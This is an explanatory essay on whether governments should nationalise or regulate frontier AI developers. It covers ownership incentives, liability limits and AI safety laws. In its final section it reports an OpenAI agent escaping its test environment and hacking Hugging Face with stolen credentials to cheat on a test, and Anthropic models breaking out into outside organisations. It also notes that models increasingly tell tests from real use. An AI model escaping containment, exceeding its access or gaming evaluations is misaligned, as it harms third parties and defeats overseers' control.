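# Nationalisation or regulation of AI companies: what each does to safety and release decisions

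## What nationalisation and regulation mean for an AI company

A frontier AI developer is a company or public body that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are American companies with private shareholders: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A government that wants to influence such a company can nationalise it, which means taking ownership of all of it, or enough to control its decisions. Alternatively, it can regulate the company, which means setting and enforcing rules while someone else owns and runs it.

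Most government actions and proposals fall between nationalisation and regulation, and public debate tends to blur the difference. In 2026 Italy's Five Star Movement called for "state-run" AI. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) objected that the phrase conflated two aims: having the state fund and manage AI models, and keeping data and security under Italian control, an aim private companies could also meet.

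### Training a model and releasing it

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text, images and code, in data centres full of specialised chips. It then refines the model for particular tasks and lets it use more computing power while it works out an answer. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from these later steps. Regulatory approval given when the first round of training ends may therefore cover a much weaker model than the one customers get.

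Before release, developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon. The tests are often inconclusive. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons, but released them with extra safeguards. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so developers might not notice a dangerous ability until after release.

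The release decision covers whether and when to make a model available, to whom, and with what safeguards. A developer can keep a model for its own staff, offer it to chosen customers, or open it to everyone through an app. It can also take the irreversible step of publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone can download and run the model.

Anthropic's model Mythos shows why it matters who gets access to a model. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, Anthropic considered the model's skill at cyberattacks dangerous in the wrong hands, so it withheld Mythos from the public and gave it to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. Anthropic chose the recipients under its own policy, and it is still normal for companies to set their own rules. Twelve companies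 published or updated plans for managing such risks in 2025. Most of this work is voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law.

### Why a private owner may spend too little on safety

The usual economic case for government involvement is based on externalities, which are harms or benefits to people who had no part in the decision.

Suppose an extra month of testing would cost a developer $50 million in lost sales. Suppose it would also remove a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that does $20 billion of damage, mostly to people who never bought the product. On average the testing saves the world $200 million, so it is well worth doing. But if lawsuits and lost customers would make the developer bear only a tenth of the damage, the testing saves the developer $20 million, and a developer that looks only at its own accounts will skip it. (The numbers are invented.)

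More generally, let $c$ be the cost of a precaution, $p$ the amount by which it lowers the chance of an accident, $H$ the harm the accident would do, and $a$ the share of that harm the developer would end up paying for. Society gains from the precaution when $pH > c$. The developer gains only when $apH > c$. The trouble lies in the gap between the two, where

$$apH < c < pH.$$

Liability law works by raising $a$. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, for instance, counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes producers liable, without proof of fault, for the harm it causes. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so for a large enough catastrophe $a$ becomes very small however strict the law is.

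This argument is theoretical, and the real values of $a$ and $p$ for a frontier model are mostly guesswork. Reputation and the views of staff can push a developer towards caution even where its legal exposure is small, and Anthropic did give up sales by holding Mythos back. Externalities can also be positive. If a model would speed up medical research, most of the benefit goes to patients who will never pay the developer, so a private owner may release it too late or too narrowly. The argument gives a reason to expect too little spending on preventing harm to outsiders, but it does not establish how large the shortfall is or that a government owner would close it.

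### Control and profit as separate rights

Ownership sounds like one thing, but economists split it into two kinds of right, and a government can acquire either without the other.

Residual control rights are the right to decide whatever no contract or law has settled. They matter a great deal in AI because no contract can list everything a new model might do or every use a customer might find for it. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 was close to a dispute over these rights. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models for classified government work but ruled out mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reportedly objected. On The Cairo Review's reading, both sides agreed that AI should be useful to the state but disagreed over who gets to draw the line between safe and necessary uses. A private owner can refuse a customer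 unless it has signed a promise not to. If the state owned Anthropic, the same refusal would last only as long as the officials in charge wanted it to.

Cash-flow rights are the right to a share of a company's profits, and a state can hold them without any control over the company. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, recommends that a separate public wealth fund hold a small stake, with its votes capped or suspended, and that the stake be kept away from any ministry that regulates or buys AI. A golden share, by contrast, can give the state considerable control and almost no profit. It is a special share that lets the state veto specified decisions, whatever the size of its financial stake.

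Many current proposals promise both money and safety from the same ownership stake, but a mechanism can redistribute AI's gains and fail entirely to strengthen public oversight, or the reverse. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, asks which ownership mechanisms do each.

### The range of arrangements

The table lists nine arrangements, roughly in order from least to most state involvement. The entries describe the usual case, and a particular contract or statute can change any of them.

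| Arrangement | Who decides on release | Who keeps the profit | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | The developer | Private shareholders | The developer, under ordinary liability law |
| Disclosure duties | The developer, which must report specified facts | Private shareholders | The developer, which also faces penalties for failing to report |
| Pre-release testing | The developer, after government or outside testers have examined the model | Private shareholders | The developer |
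| Licensing | The regulator can refuse; the developer decides within the terms of its licence | Private shareholders | The developer; the regulator answers politically for what it approved |
| Passive stake (no board seat, little or no voting) | The developer's managers and board | Private shareholders and the state, in proportion to their shares | The developer; the state can lose what its shares are worth |
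| Golden share | The developer, unless release is on the list of decisions the state can veto | Private shareholders, almost entirely | The developer; the state answers politically for its vetoes |
| Voting stake | The board, which the state influences through its votes and controls if it has a majority | Private shareholders and the state, in proportion to their shares | The developer; the state answers politically for how it votes |
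| State-owned company | Managers whom the state appoints and can replace | The state | The company, up to what it owns; beyond that, the state only if it chooses to pay or a law makes it |
| Government department | A minister or senior official | The treasury, if there is any profit | The state, as far as its own law lets people sue it |

Control over release and the division of profit can change independently. A strict licence takes the final decision on release away from the developer but leaves all the profit with private shareholders. A passive 20 per cent state stake gives the state a fifth of the profit without changing who decides on release. Several kinds of state shareholding therefore give the state less power to stop a dangerous release than regulation does, so shareholding should not be treated as a stronger version of regulation.

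Some neighbouring rows also differ less in practice than their names suggest. Pre-release testing becomes licensing if the government's testers can block a release. The Trump administration was careful to keep the two separate in its executive order of June 2026, which set up a voluntary programme for developers to share new models with the government. *Do You Trust the Government to Control AI?* (Brown, 2026) reports that the order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

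The most prominent example of a voluntary commitment is the accord that executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of checks: internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board that receives the reports. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* says the accord sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and doesn't specify what an auditor must test. The accord therefore belongs in the top row, even though its contents resemble what a regulator might demand.

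The US government already holds a golden share in US Steel, which it obtained as a condition of approving the company's sale to Nippon Steel. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the administration has used the share to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. For AI companies, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that would move half the equity of covered companies to a public fund, with votes and board seats attached, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies*.

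The last column is the least clear. A privately owned developer is at least a separate body that victims can sue and regulators can fine. Once the state holds shares, it may gain or lose money depending on the outcome of its own investigations. Kalash warns that a government cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once without firm institutional barriers between the roles.

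### Soft nationalisation

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, researchers at the think tank Convergence Analysis, predicted that US government control of AI companies would grow piece by piece, as officials became more worried about national security and chose whichever tools would address the worry most efficiently. They called this process soft nationalisation. They thought it unlikely that the government would gather frontier research into a single project like the one that built the atomic bomb, as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had predicted in the best-known forecast of the time.

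Their list has thirteen sets of levers, each running from mild to severe. Oversight ranges from monitoring to permanent government staff inside the company, as the US nuclear regulator has at power plants. Limits on development range from a duty to report large training runs, through prior approval and licensing, to an outright ban. Other levers cover customers, computing power, security clearances for staff, classified research, cybersecurity and the power to switch a model off. The government could also take shares in the company, from a minority stake of perhaps 10 to 25 per cent, through golden shares and majority ownership (as with General Motors in 2009), to a full buyout.

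Full takeover comes last in this account because it is the most expensive option and adds little. The parent companies of several developers were each already worth more than $1 trillion in 2024, and their AI work was tightly bound up with the rest of their business. A takeover would also provoke legal and political resistance, and policymakers would fear ending the competition that had put American companies ahead. A government that mainly wants to keep a model away from adversaries and available for defence can do both without owning anything. Cheng and Katzke did not rule takeover out, but their example is a small biotechnology startup in 2035 whose software makes lethal viruses easy to design, not a company the size of Google.

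As predicted, Washington has so far not taken over any frontier developer. Its control short of ownership has grown, much as predicted. Five developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, agreed to voluntary evaluation by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests models under agreements with developers. The June 2026 order added a 30-day route for giving the government access before release. Later that month the government went further and temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. Several AI executives reportedly now believe that officials expect early access to new models, even though the order calls it voluntary. The Cairo Review concludes that soft nationalisation is already under way and that outright takeover remains an option for a crisis.

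It also expects the escalation to come in stages: first visibility (reports, evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters), then conditional permission for some deployments, then the integration of developers into classified and military work. In 2026 the United States is mostly at the first stage, with some early and rather improvised steps beyond it.

The record supports a weaker pattern than the ratchet Cheng and Katzke proposed, because government control has not risen steadily. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the arrangements that followed in 2026 were formally voluntary.

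They also seem to have missed the financial motive behind much of the recent interest in state shareholding. Their model focuses on national security and gives economic aims a minor role. When the government took a 9.9 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* called it a marked shift from decades of grants and tax incentives. By mid-2026 officials were discussing similar stakes with AI developers, and Dolan, in *Automatic for the people?*, quotes Trump describing the idea as almost "a partnership with the American public". Sharing the gains from AI is a different goal from controlling it, and may lead governments to take stakes that security concerns alone would never have justified.

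The thesis is also hard to test. If ordinary government contracts and reporting rules count as soft nationalisation, then nearly any government activity confirms it, and the defence and nuclear industries have been softly nationalised for decades. Its testable claim is that takeover will remain a last resort, and two years without a takeover are weak evidence for that. The legal and financial obstacles look large to a government that sees AI as an important industry, but they might look small to one that believed a private company was about to build something capable of overturning the balance of power. No government has yet acted on that belief.

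### Who argues for what

Proposals for public ownership differ in their reasons and in how much they would nationalise. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the state to take over AI companies because of the danger they pose. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning both companies into government agencies if investors lose faith in them. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend public stakes for their civic benefits. The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett would nationalise only parts of the industry.

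Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, answers Baig and Annett that the state does better as a referee than as the main player. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, have both called for federal regulation, although Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Altman saying that building human-level AI might have been better as a government project. (Altman thought this unlikely to happen.)

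The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects licensing and all forms of state ownership but accepts broad taxes and rules that apply to all industries. Analysts at the Cato Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute were pleased that the June order did not include licensing, but worried that even its voluntary programme gave officials too much discretion. Trump fits none of these camps. He has told AI companies to police themselves while considering whether the government should own part of them.

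## How ownership changes what a developer gains from safety

A private developer that skips a month of testing keeps the money it saves, while outsiders bear most of the added risk. A state owner has less reason to skip testing, because it is supposed to look after those outsiders too. But the people who run a state laboratory are employees, and they may gain little from doing safety research, or anything else, especially well. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models both effects, but it was written with prisons, schools and rubbish collection in mind, so the model needs some adapting to apply to AI.

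### The Hart, Shleifer and Vishny model

A government wants a service, and a manager provides it using a facility such as a prison. For a frontier AI developer, the facility would be the data centres and the models. The government and the manager sign a contract for a basic service at a fixed price. Because no contract can foresee everything, the manager is still free to put effort into two further activities.

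Effort $e$ goes into cutting costs. It saves $c(e)$ and does harm $b(e)$. Effort $i$ goes into improving quality, and the improvement is worth $\beta(i)$ after its own costs. For an AI developer, read $e$ as the effort that goes into finding tests to skip and $i$ as safety research. Both sides can observe all this, but neither can prove it to a court, so the contract can't reward the research or punish the skipped tests. If we measure effort in money, society's gain on top of the basic service is

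$$S = c(e) - b(e) + \beta(i) - e - i.$$

This is largest when $c'(e) - b'(e) = 1$ and $\beta'(i) = 1$, where primes denote the change from one more unit of effort. The manager should add effort until another dollar of it yields only a dollar of net benefit.

Ownership matters because changing how the facility works needs the owner's permission. Suppose the manager owns it. The manager can then cut costs without asking anyone and keeps the whole saving, while the harm falls on the public. An improvement in quality is different, because the government will pay extra for it only under a new agreement. Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gain from any new agreement equally, so the manager ends up with $c(e) + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(i) - e - i$ plus a fixed amount. The manager's best choice satisfies

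$$c'(e) = 1, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\beta'(i) = 1.$$

A private owner ignores the harm $b$ when deciding how far to cut costs, so it cuts them too much. It also does too little safety research, because it pays the full cost but gets only half the benefit.

Now suppose the state owns the facility and employs the manager. Both kinds of change need the state's approval, so the two sides bargain over the net gain, $c - b + \beta$, with the harm included. The state has another option, however. It can dismiss the manager, hire someone else, and still use whatever part of the manager's ideas has become common knowledge inside the organisation. Hart and colleagues write $\lambda$ for the share of the gains that the state can't get without this particular manager. At $\lambda = 1$ the manager is irreplaceable. At $\lambda = 0$ anyone could carry the ideas out, and the manager has nothing to bargain with.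 The manager receives half of the share $\lambda$, which gives

$$\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left(c'(e) - b'(e)\right) = 1, \qquad \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\beta'(i) = 1.$$

A state manager therefore takes harm into account but has only a weak incentive to do anything, so they do less cost cutting and less safety research than would be best. Unless $\lambda = 1$, the state manager does even less safety research than the private owner.

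In the model, neither form of ownership is always better. State ownership does better when the harm from cutting costs is nearly as large as the savings, and either quality improvements matter little or state managers are hard to replace. Private ownership does better when that harm is small, or when there is little to cut and state managers have weak incentives.

### A worked example

Let $c = 4\sqrt{e}$, $b = \theta\sqrt{e}$ and $\beta = 4\sqrt{i}$, with $\lambda = 0.5$. The number $\theta$ sets how harmful skipped testing is. At $\theta = 1$ each dollar saved does 25 cents of harm, and at $\theta = 3$ it does 75 cents. (These functions are invented. Hart and colleagues assume that $b$ gets steeper as cutting goes on, which $\theta\sqrt{e}$ does not, but for any $\theta$ below 4 the conditions above still pick out the right answer.)

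| | $e$ at $\theta=1$ | $e$ at $\theta=3$ | $i$ in both cases | Surplus at $\theta=1$ | Surplus at $\theta=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 2.25 | 0.25 | 4.00 | 6.25 | 4.25 |
| Private owner | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| State owner | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 2.73 | 1.86 |

At $\theta = 3$, the private owner saves 8 by skipping tests but causes 6 in harm. Its safety research is worth 4 and its efforts cost 5 in total, leaving a surplus of 1. The state manager skips almost no tests and does research worth only 2, but its surplus is higher, at 1.86. The private owner has the larger surplus at $\theta = 1$, and the state manager overtakes it near $\theta = 2.5$.

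State ownership is the better option at $\theta = 3$ only because it avoids harmful cuts. Its safety research is worth half as much as the private owner's and a quarter of the best possible. The model therefore doesn't support the argument that a state laboratory would do more safety research.

The result also depends on $\lambda$, which nobody has measured for an AI developer. At $\theta = 3$, state ownership gives the better result as long as $\lambda$ is above about 0.25. If a few researchers hold much of the know-how, $\lambda$ could be close to 1, and state ownership would then yield 3.19. But those researchers can also leave for a competitor, which the model does not include.

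### Adding a regulator

So far the private owner has faced no penalty for harm. Suppose a regulator charges it a share $\rho$ of the harm that its skipped tests do. The owner now chooses $e$ so that

$$c'(e) - \rho\, b'(e) = 1.$$

The charge moves money from the company to the government, so it does not itself change the total surplus. At $\theta = 3$, the regulated private owner produces a larger surplus than the state once $\rho$ exceeds about 0.21. The surplus is 2.69 with half the harm charged and 3.25 with all of it charged. Quite weak regulation is enough here because the private owner starts with an advantage in safety research and only needs to cut somewhat less.

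This extension is an illustration and is not from the paper, which does not model regulation separately. Hart and colleagues remark that any regulatory policy can be read as an incomplete contract, so existing rules are already part of the basic agreement, and $e$ is the harmful cost-cutting they don't cover. Since the paper assumes that nobody can prove this remaining harm in court, a strict reading would set $\rho$ at zero. A positive $\rho$ means that regulators can detect and charge for some of the harm the contract doesn't cover, and the example also assumes that they can do so for free.

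The threshold of 0.21 depends on the numbers chosen and shouldn't be taken as an estimate. If state managers were irreplaceable, the regulator would have to charge about 83 per cent of the harm before private ownership did better. Whatever the numbers, a state owner should be compared with a regulated private owner, and most of the safety argument for nationalisation then depends on how much harm a regulator can make a company pay for.

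Shleifer drew a stronger conclusion in a later essay, *State Versus Private Ownership* (1998). He argued that governments can often meet social goals through contracts and regulation instead of ownership, and that competition, reputation and non-profit providers strengthen the case for private ownership.

### Evidence from prisons, ambulances and care homes

No one has tested the model directly on AI developers, but economists have tested its main prediction in other services. The model predicts that private providers will be cheaper and will do well on whatever the contract measures, but may do worse on what it leaves out.

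*The Quality and Efficiency Between Public and Private Firms* (Knutsson and Tyrefors, 2022) compares public and private ambulances in Stockholm County. Patients were assigned to ambulances effectively at random, so differences in outcome are hard to attribute to differences between patients. Private ambulances cost less and had better response times, which the contracts covered. But their patients had a 1.4 per cent higher risk of dying within three years, which adds up to 420 more deaths a year, probably because private firms saved money on the quality of their staff.

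Prisons offer weaker evidence. Hart and colleagues estimated that private prisons were perhaps 10 per cent cheaper, mostly because their guards cost less. When Tennessee compared one private prison with two state-run prisons over fifteen months, the private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while the state-run prisons reported 21 and 51. The state rated all three as very good overall and thought that differences in reporting might explain the gap.

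Evidence from Swedish elderly care points the other way. Bergman and colleagues (2016), as summarised by the blog Healthcare Economist, followed local services from 1990 to 2009 and found that opening them to private providers lowered mortality, even though mortality is hard to write into a contract. Privatisation also brought more competition, which may explain the improvement. Together, the Swedish studies suggest that harmful cost-cutting is a real danger but does not follow from private ownership alone.

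Frontier AI resembles two other cases in the paper, weapons production and control of nuclear weapons, on which Hart and colleagues reach opposite conclusions about private ownership. They favour private weapons makers because a buyer can specify how a weapon must perform and because new designs matter enormously. They oppose private control of nuclear weapons because a company that held them could exploit gaps in its contract to demand money in an emergency. The government would have to wait for a clear breach before acting against the company, whereas it can dismiss a general on suspicion alone. A model that passes well-defined safety tests looks like a weapon that meets its specification. The comparison with nuclear weapons is more apt if a model's dangerous uses are hard to predict and whoever controls it could threaten the government.

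### Whether a state owner would behave as the model assumes

The government in the model wants what is best for everyone in society except the manager. A real government might care less about harm, or only about harm to its own citizens, although an AI system's failures can easily harm people in other countries.

If the state in this example ignored harm completely at $\theta = 3$, its surplus would rise slightly, from 1.86 to 2.00. It would permit more skipped testing, but only slightly more, because the manager gains little from savings, and the original amount was below the best level. So the state's advantage over the private owner in this case comes mainly from weak incentives and hardly at all from concern for the public. The protection from weak incentives would disappear if the state gave its managers large rewards for speed or savings, as a government racing a foreign competitor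 might.

Hart and colleagues also consider politicians who serve themselves. A corrupt politician prefers to privatise even when public ownership would be better for society, because a private owner expects profits and will pay a bribe to get them. A public manager has much less to offer, because the next official can dismiss them. A politician who wants jobs for supporters tends to prefer state ownership. The size of each distortion varies by country, and the model doesn't show which is worse for AI.

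Another assumption is that managers respond only to money and effort. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos, which lost it some sales, doesn't fit this assumption very well. A large developer's managers are also usually not its only owners. Hart and colleagues expect that managers and shareholders together would still cut costs too much, because they can divide the savings between themselves. The effect on research is less clear. Scattered shareholders find it harder than a government does to replace a manager, which strengthens the manager's incentive to do research, but the manager must share the rewards with them as well as with the customer.

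### The soft budget constraint

The model assumes that the state can replace its managers more easily than the market can. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* instead argues that incentives in state bodies are weak because state managers lack control rights and because it is rational for the government to give them softer budgets.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term soft budget constraint while studying socialist economies, where loss-making state firms expected the government to rescue them. Maskin, Kornai and Roland (2003), in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, review the theory that followed. The difficulty is that a rescue can make sense at the time even when everybody would have been better off without the expectation of one. Suppose a state laboratory has spent $10 billion on a model that needs another $3 billion to finish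 and will be worth $5 billion. The $10 billion has gone whatever happens, so the government should pay the $3 billion. But managers who foresee that decision have less reason to keep the project under control at the start. (The figures are invented.)

A laboratory that can count on more money from the state has less need to skip tests in order to survive. But it also has less financial reason to prevent accidents, because the treasury will cover the losses. For the same reason, fines are a much weaker deterrent unless they affect the managers' own pay or jobs.

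Private companies can have soft budgets too. If investors believe the US government would never let a leading AI developer fail, the developer can borrow and spend as if taxpayers would cover part of its losses. How much this weakens its caution depends on the terms of the rescue. If shareholders would lose everything in a rescue and managers would lose their jobs, they still have good reason to avoid a disaster. So the proposal to turn OpenAI and Anthropic into government agencies if investors abandon them could leave these incentives fairly intact or damage them badly, depending on what shareholders would get.

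### Damage beyond a company's worth

Private ownership gives a company too little reason to prevent losses larger than it can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. That person will treat the accident the same as one that costs $30,000, because they have nothing more to lose.

Suppose a developer spends $x$ on care, and the chance of an accident, $p(x)$, falls as $x$ rises. If an accident would do harm $H$, the best level of care minimises $x + p(x)H$. A developer worth only $W$, with $W$ less than $H$, minimises $x + p(x)W$ instead and so takes less care. The share of harm that liability can make a developer pay, called $a$ in the earlier argument about externalities, is therefore at most $W/H$. A company worth $100 billion that risks a $2 trillion catastrophe would pay for at most 5 per cent of the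 harm.

This also limits what courts can do in the worked example, where the regulator had to charge at least 21 per cent. If the harm from skipped tests comes as a rare catastrophe, lawsuits can recover that share only if the company is worth more than about a fifth of the damage. A parent company worth over $1 trillion would meet that condition for most imaginable accidents. But its market value depends largely on expected profits, and a catastrophe caused by its own product might destroy much of that value before the victims could claim it.

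Shavell argues that a company with too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause takes too little care and also takes on risky activities it should avoid altogether. His example is a power company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage. The AI equivalent is training or releasing a model that is too risky to justify even with any reasonable amount of testing.

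The form of liability makes some difference. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, so more care only lowers its chance of having to pay. Under a negligence rule, a company that took proper care pays nothing. This gives it a much stronger reason to meet the required standard, and even a company worth less than the damage it could cause may meet it. The European Union's new product liability rules lack this advantage because they require no proof of fault. But courts can apply a negligence rule only if they know what proper care is, and there is little agreement about that for frontier models.

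Shavell goes through several remedies, and each has a gap:

- **Compulsory insurance** makes a company pay for the full risk through its premiums. But if the insurer can't see how careful the company is, full cover removes the reason to be careful at all. A company worth $200 million with a $1 billion policy might inspect less than one with no insurance, which at least stands to lose its $200 million.
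- **A minimum level of assets** keeps out companies that could never pay. It also keeps out small companies that would willingly pay for the average risk they create, just not for the worst case.
- **Liability for a parent company** brings in more money, and it reduces risk if the parent can control what its subsidiary does.
- **Criminal penalties** can frighten managers who have no more money to lose, though prisons and prosecutions are costly.

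Direct safety rules avoid the problem of a developer's limited worth because they apply before any accident happens. A developer may be able to afford precautions that cost as much as the average loss, even if it could never pay for the accident itself. However, the regulator has to know which precautions to require. Safety rules also leave the developer to decide whether to take on the activity at all. A company that obeys every rule still pays nothing for the remaining risk, so it may go ahead with a model that isn't worth the danger. Preventing this requires either a power to refuse permission or a charge for the remaining risk.

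State ownership in principle avoids the limit that bankruptcy places on how much a developer can pay for harm, because a national government can absorb losses that would bankrupt almost any company. But the government may choose not to pay, and the managers of a state laboratory are no richer than those of other laboratories.

The Hart, Shleifer and Vishny model also assumes that cutting costs never does more harm than it saves, which in the worked example means that $\theta$ stays below 4. Very large harms can break this assumption. If a shortcut saves $10 million but adds a 1 in 100 chance of a $20 billion accident, the expected harm is $200 million, twenty times the saving. A state owner that cared about the harm would refuse the shortcut. A private owner would take it, or would want payment for not taking it, unless a rule or penalty prevented this. For catastrophic risks, the case against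 an unregulated private owner is therefore stronger than the example suggests.

### Whether customers will pay for safety

In the worked example, a private owner still does some safety research because the government buys the results and the owner keeps half their value. Much of a frontier developer's safety research has no such buyer. If nobody pays for it, a profit-seeking owner does none, and the surplus under private ownership at $\theta = 1$ drops from 5.00 to 2.00, below the 2.73 under state ownership. At $\theta = 3$, even if the owner is charged for all the harm from skipped tests, the surplus is only 0.25, compared with 1.86 under state ownership. A regulator would then have to require or fund safety research as well as penalise harm.

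Customers are the most obvious private buyers of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), a theoretical paper, models a company that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, which are harmed when the model misbehaves. For example, a travel agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. A safer model reduces such harm, so the firms will pay more for it. This gives the provider a reason to invest in safety even if it is never blamed or sued.

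That reason is weaker because the provider commits its safety spending before it bargains with each firm over the access fee. It then receives only part of the value it created, much like the private owner who keeps half of $\beta$, so it may invest too little. The firms could all gain by paying it to do more, but they negotiate separately and each prefers to let the others pay. Having more customers helps, since one investment makes the model safer for every firm that uses it. The provider also invests more when firms pay a subscription than when they pay for each unit of text.

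The customer firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with lower accident costs can take sales from its competitors. However, stronger competition also reduces their profits and sometimes total safety spending.

Tsoy also analyses the effects of regulation in this market. A minimum safety standard raises investment if it is high enough to matter, though a very strict one may drive the provider out or persuade firms not to use AI. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider only raises the provider's fee to cover it. Adding new liability for the provider raises investment if safety work can prevent most of the accidents in question. If it can't, the new liability mainly makes the whole business less profitable, and investment may fall.

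These results concern everyday failures such as toxic language and bad advice, and Tsoy leaves catastrophic risk out of the model. Customers push for safety only to the extent that accidents harm them, so market pressure is probably weakest for the harms that worry governments most. A travel agency, for example, will pay for a chatbot that doesn't embarrass it, but it has no commercial reason to pay extra for one that won't help a stranger make a biological weapon.

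Tsoy does not compare private with state-owned providers. A state-owned provider selling to the same firms could also charge more for a safer model. But if its managers kept little of that revenue and expected the treasury to cover any shortfall, the higher price would give them less incentive to make the model safer.

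## How a regulator gets safety from a private owner

In the worked example, private ownership did better than state ownership once a regulator could make the owner pay for about a fifth of the harm from its skipped tests. In practice, regulators do this indirectly, through four steps that can each fail: a legislature writes a duty, the developer reports on how it meets the duty, someone checks the report, and a breach leads to a penalty.

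An incident in July 2026 tested much of this chain. OpenAI was running two models in an environment it believed was isolated. Its AI agent escaped and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that the agent was looking for secret information that would let it cheat on the test it was taking. California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November.

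### The laws in the European Union, California and New York

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, with stricter duties for those that pose "systemic risk". *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists the main ones: evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission can also demand documents, run its own evaluations and order a company to withdraw a model.

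California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) relies mostly on disclosure. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this but adds a dedicated office that can write further rules.

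| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models; the Act presumes systemic risk above $10^{25}$ training operations | Models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations | Same as California |
| Main duties on large developers | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, protect models from theft, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a framework; publish a report with each new model; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Same as California, plus a disclosure statement every two years |
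| Deadline for reporting an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties in force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

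The federal government has no equivalent. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that officials considered making the reviews in the June 2026 order mandatory but dropped the idea. In an earlier order, of 11 December 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot overturn a state law; only Congress or a court can do that. But under its own terms SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so an act of Congress could remove it quickly.

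### Where the written duty stops short

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack. The reason seems to be the law's definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four kinds. Two require a death or injury. Another requires harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that escapes during a test and steals data without hurting anyone would fit only the fourth kind, if any.

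California's lawsuit therefore rests on older, more general law. It accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has found. Anthropic's models had also broken out of their test environments and into three outside organisations, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* notes.

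SB 53's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations is also a weakness because it measures computing power rather than ability. A developer that learns to train more efficiently can build a more capable model that the law doesn't cover. The law partly addresses this by requiring a state department to recommend updates every year from January 2027.

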